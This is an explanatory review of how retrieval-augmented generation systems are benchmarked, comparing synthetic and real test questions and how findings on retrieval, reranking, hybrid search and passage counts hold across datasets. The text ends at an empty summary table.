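DataMorgana supplied the test questions for a 2025 competition at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report that 70 teams applied, the organisers accepted 40, and 25 submitted answers. Every team had to search the same sample of 15 million web documents and generate answers with the same model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, so differences between teams came from how they searched and wrote their prompts.

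On 12 May 2025, each team received 500 unseen questions and had two hours to answer them, or about 14 seconds per question. This left little opportunity to adjust a system to the test. The teams competed in two sessions, which shared only 105 questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each answer into claims, then scored how much of the reference answer the claims covered and how many of them were relevant to the question. The organisers combined the two scores on a scale from −1 to 2. The best teams in the two sessions scored 1.20 and 1.23. All 25 teams did better than Falcon3 without any documents, which scored 0.34 and 0.31.

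People then marked the answers of 13 leading teams to the 105 shared questions. Their combined marks had a correlation of 0.88 with Claude's, and both rankings had the same top four teams, in a different order. This is good evidence that the automatic marking was consistent with human marking, but weaker evidence about the reference answers, which Claude had also written, because the human markers relied on them too. Most teams had tuned their systems on DataMorgana questions, so the ranking may favour systems suited to that style.

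### The published questions and their difficulty

In *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025), the organisers published the 895 different questions from the two sessions, with reference answers and source documents. Many pages in a web corpus make poor sources, so the organisers had a language model list topics and search for pages about them. The model then scored each page for qualities such as factual content, credibility and freshness, and the organisers kept only pages that passed the thresholds.

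They used eight sets of categories, with additions such as politeness and spelling mistakes. For the 137 questions that compare two things or cover two aspects of one, the model also searched for a second document to supply the missing information. The eight sets allow 8,064 combinations, about nine for every question, so researchers can compare categories within a set but not most combinations. Because DataMorgana picks from each set independently, it can request odd combinations, such as a very polite search query of fewer than seven words. According to the preprint, the tool doesn't enforce consistency between categories.

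Each question also has a difficulty score and a discrimination score, which come from item response theory. This is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, based on who answered what correctly. The version that Carmel and colleagues used gives the probability that system *j* answers question *i* correctly as

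$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where θ is the system's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The table applies the formula to four invented questions and two systems with skills of 0 and 1.

| Question | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Skill 0 | Skill 1 | Gap |
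|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Sharp | 0 | 3 | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Blurred | 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Very hard | 4 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

A benchmark full of questions like the last one would look demanding but would hardly distinguish between these two systems.

Item response theory also puts the two sessions on a common scale, which is useful because different teams answered different questions. Kendall's tau between the teams' estimated skills and their leaderboard positions was 0.77 in the first session and almost 1 in the second.

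The difficulty scores have a correlation of −0.97 with teams' average score on each question, so they add little information beyond that average. Questions that need two documents were harder on average (0.09) than those that need one (−1.08). Most other differences between categories were not statistically significant, although keyword queries and questions with spelling mistakes tended to be harder.

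The published discrimination scores average 0.06 for single-document questions and −0.21 for two-document questions. These values are probably logarithms of *a*. In the formula, a negative *a* would mean that weaker systems do better than stronger ones and that systems score higher on more difficult questions, which doesn't fit the correlation of −0.97.

All the scores come from systems built on Falcon3 and may not apply to systems built on other models. As a check, Carmel and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4.1 and several Llama models without documents, and they also did worse on the harder questions. GPT-4.1 scored higher than some of the competing teams, so a large model can answer some of the questions from memory.

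### Ranking systems with human and synthetic questions

Synthetic questions could be easier or harder than real ones and still be useful if they rank systems in the same order. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether they do on four datasets. SQuAD and ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, both use Wikipedia. Launchpad and Sales contain questions that people asked internal assistants at the software company Pega. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic ones for each from a sample of 20 to 50 documents, using a simple prompt and no filter.

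The team ranked the same systems with both kinds of question and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For *n* systems,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

With four systems there are six pairs. If the two rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The first experiment compared four systems that used the same generator but different retrieval settings. The baseline received up to five passages that were similar enough to the question. Two others received up to one and up to ten such passages, and the fourth received the top ten regardless of similarity. The rankings from the two kinds of question mostly agreed. Averaged over the datasets, tau was 0.84 when the team scored answers with BLEU, and 0.67 with ROUGE-L or a measure of similarity in meaning.

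The exception was context precision, which measures how highly a system ranks the relevant passages. Its tau was only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer the synthetic questions, so every setting scored well on them, but the setting with only one passage did clearly worse on most sets of human questions.

The second experiment kept retrieval the same and varied the generator among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Agreement was inconsistent, and tau was close to zero or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure. A developer who relied on the synthetic questions could have chosen a worse model.

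The samples are too small for firm conclusions, and van Elburg and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had so few systems. Four of the 24 possible orders of four systems give a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would agree that well one time in six. The first experiment was also an easy test, because its systems differed mainly in how much text they retrieved, and those that retrieved more usually scored higher on both kinds of question. The experiment doesn't show that synthetic questions would identify the better of two different retrievers.

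One possible reason for the disagreement about generators is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic reference answers, which may favour models that write like it. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer, so the questions must matter too. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for those measures and also one of the five models being ranked. In the human benchmark, the reference answers for Launchpad and Sales are an earlier assistant's replies, edited by people, so they may also favour models that write like that assistant.

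YourBench gives more encouraging evidence about ranking models. Shashidhar and colleagues generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and tested eight models on the old and new questions. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score. Within single subjects the agreement was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The paper calculates the perfect agreement from seven data points, although eight models should give eight averages. The questions test knowledge, not retrieval. They are also multiple-choice, so a model's writing style can't affect its score, which may be why the order held here but not in van Elburg and colleagues' second experiment.

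*Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) ranks 27 retrieval systems on each of its Chinese, Japanese and Korean collections, once with real queries from people who can't remember the name of something and once with simulated ones. Twenty-seven systems form 351 pairs, so the two rankings are much less likely to agree closely by chance than with only a few systems.

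### Students' questions about their faculty

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared synthetic and real questions for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, wrote 1,851 questions from 165 of the faculty's web pages and documents. The real questions came from a survey that asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. Removing duplicates left 322 questions from 89 students.

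| | Synthetic | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Pages that hold the answers | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions answered by the three most used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions with no page that answers them | 0% | 49% |

A synthetic question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student might just write "Timetable?" The academic calendar answered a quarter of the student questions that had a source. A generator that picks documents evenly, as DataMorgana does, would give each of 165 pages about 0.6% of the questions. So a builder who uses DataMorgana's percentages to match users' phrasing can still include too few questions on the topics users ask about most.

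The researchers then tested three retrieval set-ups with the same embedding model. Two used only dense retrieval, in different databases, and the third combined it with BM25. The student results cover only the 165 questions that had a source page.

| Set-up | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
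| Dense plus BM25, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | |

All three set-ups scored 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the synthetic ones. The different sizes of the two sets don't explain the gap. When Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the hybrid set-up never scored below 82.4%.

A developer with only the synthetic questions would choose the hybrid set-up, which led on those by almost five points. On the students' questions it had no advantage, and it took 1.7 times as long as dense retrieval in the same database and 8 times as long as the fastest set-up. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking inverts, but the hybrid set-up trailed by only three questions out of 165, which is effectively a tie. A sample of this size could also fail to show a small benefit from BM25.

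The Hit@5 score of about 54% on the students' questions is weak evidence of how well the retrievers match questions to pages. As the last row of the table shows, a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages does as well as the best retriever. This comparison slightly favours the program, because the researchers identified the most requested pages from the same questions. The retrievers did better at putting the right page first, succeeding for about 32% of the questions, compared with 25% for always returning the academic calendar first.

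The 157 questions without a source included requests for personal or live information, and some were too vague to match with one page. Class schedules were the most common topic, but only 47% of the questions about them had a source. A good system would decline questions without a source, ask for details or refer the student to a person. Synthetic questions written from documents always have an answer, so they can't test whether a system does this.

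The students' questions also came from a survey, and students may write less in a form than they would to a chatbot, which could exaggerate the difference in length. Students often submitted several questions each, so the sample is less informative than 322 independent questions. Kucia and Gawlik still recommend using synthetic questions to check coverage, along with 50 to 100 questions from intended users before choosing a retriever.

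### Search logs from a Danish encyclopedia

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, with three synthetic sets of 1,000 each. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions in the first set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them as keyword phrases for the second and as conversational questions for the third. The comparison is based on coverage, the share of queries for which a search returned at least one document.

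On the real queries, coverage was 62.6% for dense retrieval, 72.2% for dense retrieval combined with BM25, and 86.4% for HyDE, a method in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for text similar to it. BM25 added almost 10 points on queries with a median length of 5.5 words, although it had added nothing on the students' short questions. Encyclopedia users often type the name of a topic, such as "human anatomy" in Danish, which is likely to match an article's wording. BM25 can therefore help with short queries, but coverage is a looser measure than Hit@5 because the returned documents may be the wrong ones.

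The paper's main claim is that over 90% of synthetic queries need help from a language model, compared with only 27.8% of real ones. These figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the hybrid search found nothing, while the 90% appears to come from the 93% to 95% coverage that methods using a language model reached on synthetic queries. On the synthetic keyword queries, HyDE's coverage was 32.9 points higher than the hybrid search's, so the hybrid search must have found something for about 60% of them. By the measure used for real queries, about 40% would need help. That is still more than 27.8%, but the difference is much smaller than the one in the abstract.

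Comparing two strategies gives better evidence. One uses HyDE for every query, while the other starts with the hybrid search and calls a language model only if that search finds nothing. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a query that retrieved no documents automatically scored 1.

| Queries | Lead of the step-by-step strategy over HyDE |
|---|---|
| Real | +0.14 |
| Synthetic, conversational | +0.01 |
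| Synthetic, as first written | −0.05 |
| Synthetic, keywords | −0.14 |

A developer who tested with the synthetic keywords would choose HyDE for every query. On real queries, that choice took 96 seconds per query instead of 66 and gave slightly worse answers. The keyword set was meant to look like real searches, yet it was more misleading than the conversational set. However, the leads are small, and the automatic score of 1 makes it very important to find at least one document. HyDE's higher coverage would matter less in a system that may answer from memory.

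### Harder synthetic questions

Van Elburg and colleagues found in their tests that systems consistently scored higher on synthetic questions than on human ones. Ordinary generation also produces no unanswerable questions. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to address both problems with a pipeline that generates questions they call CRUMQs.

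The pipeline extracts topics from a corpus and its existing questions, then collects recent outside articles on those topics from news and research sites. It combines two to six passages, at least one from outside the corpus, and a language model writes questions that need all of them. The corpus lacks some or all of the necessary facts, so a system limited to it can't answer fully. The pipeline then searches the corpus with each question and discards the question if a language model finds the answer in the top ten passages. Further automatic checks remove questions that need fewer steps than intended or have more than one answer. The researchers generated 3,048 questions for two corpora from TREC tracks.

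The new questions were harder than unanswerable questions from an older generator, UAEval4RAG, for two of the three models. The share of acceptable responses, such as declining or asking for clarification, fell from 67% on the older set to 24% on the new one with GPT-4o, and from 48% to 23% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 it was 28% on both sets.

They also tested for shortcuts with altered items that can't be solved by connecting the passages. On MultiHop-RAG, the news questions discussed earlier, models earned up to 96.7% of their normal score on the altered items, compared with at most 23.6% on CRUMQs.

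The low scores may reflect faulty questions or reference answers as well as difficulty, since the researchers reviewed only a subset of the items by hand. Even when models received all the necessary documents, including the outside ones, their best answer score was 31.9, against 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. The researchers call the questions realistic but did not compare them with questions from users. A question that joins six passages from news and research articles tests something very different from the students' unanswerable questions, many of which needed only a live timetable.

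## Do findings from one benchmark hold on another?

Papers on retrieval-augmented generation often recommend a technique because it raised scores on a few benchmarks. Especially common claims are that retrieval improves answers and that it helps to re-order the first search results, combine word matching with vector search, and supply more passages. Running the same systems on many datasets is the best check. Researchers who did this found that each claim held on some datasets and failed on others, and that the choice of generator often mattered as much as the dataset.

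Five studies supply most of the evidence. *BERGEN* (2024), a software library from Naver Labs Europe, came with the results of more than 500 experiments. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) varies the number of passages that the generator receives. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Wikipedia with a far larger mixture of sources. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) uses medical questions. *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (Orlova, Gubina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether results in one branch of chemistry predict results in another.

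| Study | Question sets | Generators | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BERGEN* | 10 on general knowledge | 6 open models, 1.1 to 70 billion parameters | 24.8 million Wikipedia passages |
| Hsia and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, BioASQ | 8, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku | Wikipedia or PubMed |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 of exam and factual questions | 7, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o | ten sources, 1.4 trillion tokens |
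| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 10 biomedical | 5 open models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | four, searched separately |
| Orlova and colleagues | 3 in chemistry, 50 questions each | one of the settings they varied | research papers |

### Does retrieval improve the answers?

For each question, *BERGEN*'s strongest set-up retrieved 50 passages, re-ordered them and gave the generator the best five. A language model, SOLAR 10.7B, then judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. For two of the six generators, the table shows the share of answers SOLAR accepted without retrieval and the change in percentage points with retrieval.

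| Dataset | SOLAR 10.7B, no retrieval | Change | Llama 2 70B, no retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 39.2% | +23.9 | 36.6% | +25.9 |
| Natural Questions | 65.9% | +14.4 | 65.1% | +14.0 |
| HotpotQA | 50.1% | +13.6 | 45.8% | +24.7 |
| ASQA | 69.0% | +12.1 | 67.1% | +14.4 |
| TriviaQA | 81.0% | +8.8 | 85.5% | +6.2 |
| WikiQA | 89.3% | +2.9 | 84.4% | +7.4 |
| SciQ | 90.2% | −3.0 | 83.3% | +1.8 |
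| ELI5 | 80.8% | −18.2 | 70.6% | −2.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 80.8% | −18.5 | 71.3% | −8.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 70.1% | −18.9 | 52.0% | −2.4 |

Retrieval helped most on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and hurt on ELI5 (questions that need long explanations), Wizard of Wikipedia and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). A paper could therefore conclude that retrieval reliably helps or that it reliably hurts, depending on which datasets it tested.

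Not all of the losses show that retrieval made the answers worse. On ELI5, SOLAR scored 38.6% with only the passages labelled as correct and 62.6% with passages from search, so the labels are probably incomplete. SOLAR also graded its own answers, which may have favoured those it wrote without retrieval. Self-grading can't explain all the losses, because Mixtral, another generator, lost 13 to 14 points on ELI5 and TruthfulQA.

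A weak retriever can lower scores even on a dataset where retrieval helps. On Natural Questions, SOLAR scored 65.9% without retrieval, 57.4% with the top five BM25 results and 80.3% with the strongest set-up. The gain also depends on the generator. Hsia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 generally did better with passages, except on Natural Questions, where it already did well without them. Claude Haiku, a small model from 2024, did consistently worse with passages.

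The largest models in these 2024 tests are now obsolete, and Xu and colleagues included somewhat newer ones. They also chose question sets that don't derive from a single corpus. MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro contain exam questions on many subjects, SciQ and ARC Challenge cover science, and CSBench covers computer science. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and the researchers removed those that came from Wikipedia pages. For each question, the retriever searched ten sources, including PubMed, Wikipedia, code and general web pages.

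They report the relative gain, which for a score *s* with retrieval and *c* without it is

$$\Delta = \frac{s - c}{c}$$

The table shows this gain when the system searched all ten sources together.

| Generator | SimpleQA | SciQ | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3,299% | +52% | +14% | +29% |
| Qwen3 8B | +338% | +3% | +3% | +8% |
| Qwen3 32B | +232% | −6% | +1% | +2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +180% | −8% | −1% | +2% |
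| GPT-4o | +35% | −4% | −1% | 0% |

Relative gains look very large when the starting score is close to zero. A model that improves from 1% to 34% has gained 3,300%, although two thirds of its answers are still wrong. The results show more clearly whether retrieval helped than how much it helped. It helped every model on SimpleQA, but mainly the small ones on the exam questions.

*BERGEN* found no clear relation between a model's size and its gain from retrieval, which seems to contradict this. Differences between the benchmarks' questions probably explain much of the disagreement. Even a 70-billion-parameter model knew the answer to only about a third of PopQA's questions, so it had plenty to gain from retrieval. GPT-4o scored 90% on MMLU's social science questions without documents, so knowledge leakage left little for any retriever to improve.

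Both studies tested similar generators on SciQ but got very different results. Retrieval improved Llama 3.1 8B's score by 52% in the mixed-source tests, but raised Llama 3 8B's by only one percentage point in BERGEN (77.5% to 78.6%). The studies used different corpora, retrievers and scoring methods. Xu and colleagues used exact match, which can favour retrieval because the passages may contain the expected wording. BERGEN's judge accepted more of the answers the model gave from memory, which left less room for retrieval to raise the score.

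### The biomedical result behind "1–2 points"

Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that retrieval usually changed the score by no more than one or two points. They used seven sets of open-ended questions and three of multiple-choice exam questions. Each generator answered without documents and then with five documents from one of four corpora: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic (patients' questions with doctors' replies).

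The table lists separately the results combined in the summary. The first two columns show the change in ROUGE-L, on a 100-point scale, when the system searched PubMed. The last three show average accuracy on the multiple-choice sets.

| Generator | All open-ended sets | BioASQ only | Multiple choice, no retrieval | Best corpus | Worst corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 | +5.8 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
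| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.4 | +7.1 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.8 | +4.0 | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.7 | +3.0 | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.4 | +2.3 | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

The average gain on open-ended questions is therefore about a point or less, but it includes a larger gain on BioASQ. Experts based the BioASQ questions on PubMed literature, so with PubMed as the corpus, the search could find what they had read. BioASQ has only 80 test questions here, so the exact gains are uncertain, although all five generators improved.

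The other six open-ended sets include patients' questions with free-form replies from doctors. Average ROUGE-L scores on the open-ended sets were only about 13 to 15 with or without retrieval. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so it may miss improvements that a reader would notice.

On the multiple-choice sets, retrieval usually reduced accuracy. Only 2 of the 20 combinations of generator and corpus scored higher than the generator did without retrieval, both by 0.5 points or less, and the largest loss was 7.1 points. The paper describes the two larger models as staying within one or two points of their scores without retrieval, but Llama 70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with the textbooks.

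On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Llama 70B scored 91.7% with passages from Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks. The passages' medical content doesn't easily explain this gap, so something else, such as the length or format of the prompt, may have affected the scores.

An earlier medical study, MedRAG, reported in 2024 that retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18%. It also used multiple-choice questions and PubMed, but its models were mostly larger and older, and its prompt was different. The two studies' findings on retrieval differ even within one field.

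Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that models fail to use the evidence they receive. To test this, they chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every retriever had found enough information. Llama 70B scored 41% without documents and 66% with BM25's results, while Qwen2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35%. When they mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama 70B dropped to 26%.

PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Scores below that suggest that the added text made the evidence harder to find and also changed how the models responded, perhaps by making them answer "maybe" too often. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't directly measure whether models use the evidence, but the test shows that two generators of about the same size can react in opposite ways to the same documents.

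### Does re-ordering the results help?

A reranker is a model that re-orders the retriever's first results by reading the question together with each passage. This is slower than ordinary retrieval, which processes the passages in advance, but usually more accurate.

*BERGEN* tested a reranker on the results of three retrievers. With SPLADE-v3, the strongest of the three, reranking improved the judged score in 47 of the 60 combinations of dataset and generator, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged in two. Ten of the 11 losses were on Wizard of Wikipedia and TruthfulQA, where retrieval itself hurt performance. On the datasets that benefit from retrieval, reranking helped every generator.

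The size of the gain depended on how good the first results were. The table shows SOLAR's scores on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Without reranker | With reranker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.4% | 71.6% | 14.2 |
| RetroMAE (dense) | 73.1% | 79.2% | 6.1 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 76.8% | 80.3% | 3.5 |

On the same questions and with the same generator, a paper that adds a reranker to BM25 can therefore report a gain four times as large as a paper that adds one to a strong retriever.

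Xu and colleagues concluded that reranking adds little. BERGEN gives the opposite advice, but the two studies measured gains of about the same size on factual questions. Xu and colleagues used a reranker that chose five passages from the first 30. On SimpleQA, searching all ten sources, it raised the scores of all seven generators by 3% to 10% in relative terms. In BERGEN, adding a reranker to SPLADE-v3 raised SOLAR's score by 3% to 12% on the five datasets that gained most from retrieval.

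On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and CSBench, the reranker raised scores by no more than 3%. This isn't surprising, because retrieval added little for the stronger models. The published reranking results for ARC Challenge are identical to those for SciQ in every cell, which must be a copying error. The study therefore supports conclusions about only five of its six datasets.

In the chemistry study, Orlova and colleagues estimated the average effect of each setting and found that reranking had a negative average effect in two of their three domains. These averages include combinations that nobody would choose, such as a reranker with an unsuitable chunk size, so the best system could still include a reranker. The estimates also come from a model that predicts scores, described below, not from direct comparisons of otherwise identical systems.

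The test condition matters as well, since the distractor setting in *AB-RAG* hid the reranker's effect almost completely.

### Does combining word matching with vector search help?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues merged the results of word matching and vector search by reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that ignores the original scores and uses only each passage's rank *r* in the two lists:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{words}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vectors}}}$$

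Suppose one passage about the invented Hallam ferry ranks 1st in the keyword search and 40th in the vector search, while another ranks 5th in both. The first scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026 and the second scores 2/65 = 0.031, so the second ranks higher overall. The method favours passages that both retrievers rank fairly high. This helps when both retrievers are reasonably good, but a poor one can push down a passage that the other ranked first.

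The medical study compared BM25, TF-IDF (an older word-matching method), MedCPT (a dense retriever trained on PubMed search logs) and a hybrid of BM25 and MedCPT. On open-ended questions, the hybrid had the highest average ROUGE-L for four of the five generators, but never by more than 0.2 points. On multiple-choice questions, it came first for two generators and last for Llama 70B, 2.2 points behind TF-IDF. MedCPT had no consistent advantage over BM25 despite its specialised training.

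Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that the methods differ by one or two points for any combination of generator and corpus, but in their results the gap between the best and worst method reaches 4.5 points. The largest gaps all involve the Llama models, which again suggests that the generator affects how much the choice of retriever matters.

In chemistry, Orlova and colleagues found that hybrid search had only a weak average effect in all three domains. Results were also mixed in the retrieval tests from earlier sections. Hybrid search usually helped in the tests by Teixeira de Lima and colleagues and by Hussain and Nielbo, but Kucia and Gawlik's hybrid retriever gained only on synthetic questions.

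Most of the clear gains from hybrid search are in retrieval measures, while the medical study, which found almost no gain, measured answers. A better retriever doesn't always produce better answers. Hsia and colleagues compared BM25 with ColBERT, a neural retriever, and found that ColBERT retrieved much better on Wikipedia questions. This improved the answers to single-hop questions but not to multi-hop ones. On biomedical questions, ColBERT had only a small advantage in retrieval but a larger one in the answers.

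### Do more passages help?

More passages make it more likely that the answer is somewhere in the prompt, but they also add irrelevant text. Hsia and colleagues gave eight generators between 1 and 50 passages and scored the answers by word-overlap F1. They found two patterns:

- GPT-3.5 and two Flan models improved up to ten or more passages and then levelled off.
- The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five passages and then declined steadily.

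The size of the context window didn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku had the largest window in the test, at 200,000 tokens, yet did best with at most one passage, while the Flan models could accept only 2,000 tokens. The dataset also mattered, as the Flan models reached their best score on BioASQ with a single passage.

In the version published in 2025, Hsia and colleagues report that changing the retriever, the reranker or the prompt affects scores but not these patterns, which depend mainly on how well the generator copes with irrelevant text. *RAGGED*'s summary for general readers describes this ability as more important than better retrieval. BERGEN's results limit that claim, since a better retriever and a reranker raised SOLAR's score on Natural Questions from 57.4% to 80.3%.

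Other researchers have only partly confirmed the patterns. *BERGEN* found that two or three documents were best for the Llama 2 models but not for other models of the same general design. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 50 on a subset of their medical questions, using BM25 and PubMed. Between 5 and 50 documents, ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.2 points for every generator. Multiple-choice accuracy varied much more:

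| Generator | Number of documents with the best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3 at most, then a steady decline to 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 or more |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 or more |

The best number of passages still depended on the generator when new models were tested on new questions, but the specific advice did not hold. A developer who had read in 2024 that Llama models do best with fewer than five passages would have chosen the wrong number for Llama 3.1 70B on these questions. Conclusions about a family of models may not hold for the next version, and newer models generally handle long inputs better, as the comparisons of retrieval with full-text reading showed.

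### Predicting scores in another domain

The studies so far test whether a technique helps on average, but a developer usually needs to know whether settings that worked on one collection of documents will also work on another. Orlova and colleagues tested this with questions about research papers in three branches of chemistry: oxazolidinone antibiotics, chelate metal complexes and nanozymes (nanomaterials that act like enzymes).

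They built one system with adjustable settings, such as chunk size, the number of passages from each type of search, the reranker and the generator. In each domain, they ran 648 combinations of these settings and recorded six scores per combination. Each run took about half an hour, for a total of about 324 hours per domain.

They then trained a surrogate model, a small machine-learning model that predicts a system's scores from its settings without running the system. Its predictions were accurate within a domain. The harder test was to train the surrogate on one domain and have it predict scores in another.

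The measure of accuracy is R-squared. If *y* is an actual score, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average of the actual scores,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the target domain's average, and a negative value means it does worse. The table shows four of the six scores. The first is the share of questions for which the system retrieved the right paper, and the second reflects how high it ranked that paper. The third measures how many of the expected scientific facts the answer contains, and the fourth measures the answer's similarity in meaning to a reference text.

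| Trained on | Tested on | Right paper found | Rank of right paper | Facts in the answer | Similarity (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal complexes | Nanozymes | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Metal complexes | Antibiotics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Nanozymes | Metal complexes | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Nanozymes | Antibiotics | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −1.69 |
| Antibiotics | Metal complexes | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
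| Antibiotics | Nanozymes | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The surrogate's predictions of whether the system finds the right paper and of the facts in the answer carried over to every new domain. Its predictions of text similarity sometimes failed completely. For one similarity score, R² was −1.69, which means the surrogate's squared error was 2.69 times that of guessing the average. The other two similarity scores, ROUGE-L and a comparison of embeddings, also failed when the surrogate had trained on nanozymes.

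Transfer also depended on direction. A surrogate trained on metal complexes predicted BERTScore for nanozymes fairly well (0.63), but one trained on nanozymes failed to predict it for metal complexes (−0.05). Similarity between two domains is therefore not enough to show that results will transfer from one to the other.

The successful predictions are evidence that findings generalise. Chance errors from 50 questions about antibiotics can't help predict results on 50 questions about nanozymes, so an R-squared of 0.76 must reflect effects that the two domains share. Some of those effects may be obvious, though. For example, a system that returns more passages has more chances to include the right paper, whatever the subject.

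### Does the best setting carry over?

R-squared measures how well the surrogate predicts all 648 scores, but a developer mostly cares about finding the best setting. A surrogate can do well at one and badly at the other, as an invented example with four settings shows.

| Setting | Actual score | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
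| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| R-squared | | −0.33 | 0.996 |

Prediction A is 0.25 too high everywhere, so its R-squared is negative, but it still ranks the best setting first. Prediction B is almost perfect but puts the wrong setting first, though the loss is only 0.02. The poor similarity results in chemistry could therefore be partly due to different overall levels, and the strong retrieval results don't guarantee that the best setting stays the same.

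Orlova and colleagues tested the choice of settings directly by using the surrogates to search 61,152 combinations, most of which they had never run, and then running the most promising ones. In one test, the settings selected for nanozymes using a surrogate trained only on antibiotics and metal complexes came close to the best results from the original 648 runs. This is better evidence for a developer than any R-squared value, but it covers only one target domain.

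It also helped to add a little data from the target domain, about 65 runs or 10% of the full set, to all the runs from a source domain. This raised R-squared above 0.8 on all six scores for two pairs of domains, both of which included nanozymes. The 65 runs take about 32 hours, compared with 324 for the full set. Their value also depends on how well a surrogate would do with those 65 runs alone, since it might learn much of the pattern without the source domain.

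The main weakness is the small number of questions. If a setting truly succeeds on 70% of questions, its measured score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Among 648 equally good settings with independent errors, the top scorer would appear about 20 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller, because all the settings answer the same questions and their errors are largely correlated. Still, the reported improvements in individual scores are at most 0.09, or 9 points. The gain of 0.06 in the ranking score could come from only three of the 50 questions, if the right paper moved from missing to first place for each.

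The three domains are also more alike than their subjects suggest. All the documents are chemistry papers, and all three sets have the same mix of five question scenarios, with ten questions each. Transfer between them therefore shows that results can hold across topics when the kinds of document and question stay the same. Moving from research papers to a company's emails, or from full questions to two-word searches, would be a much harder test.

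### Where each claim held and where it failed

| Claim | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|
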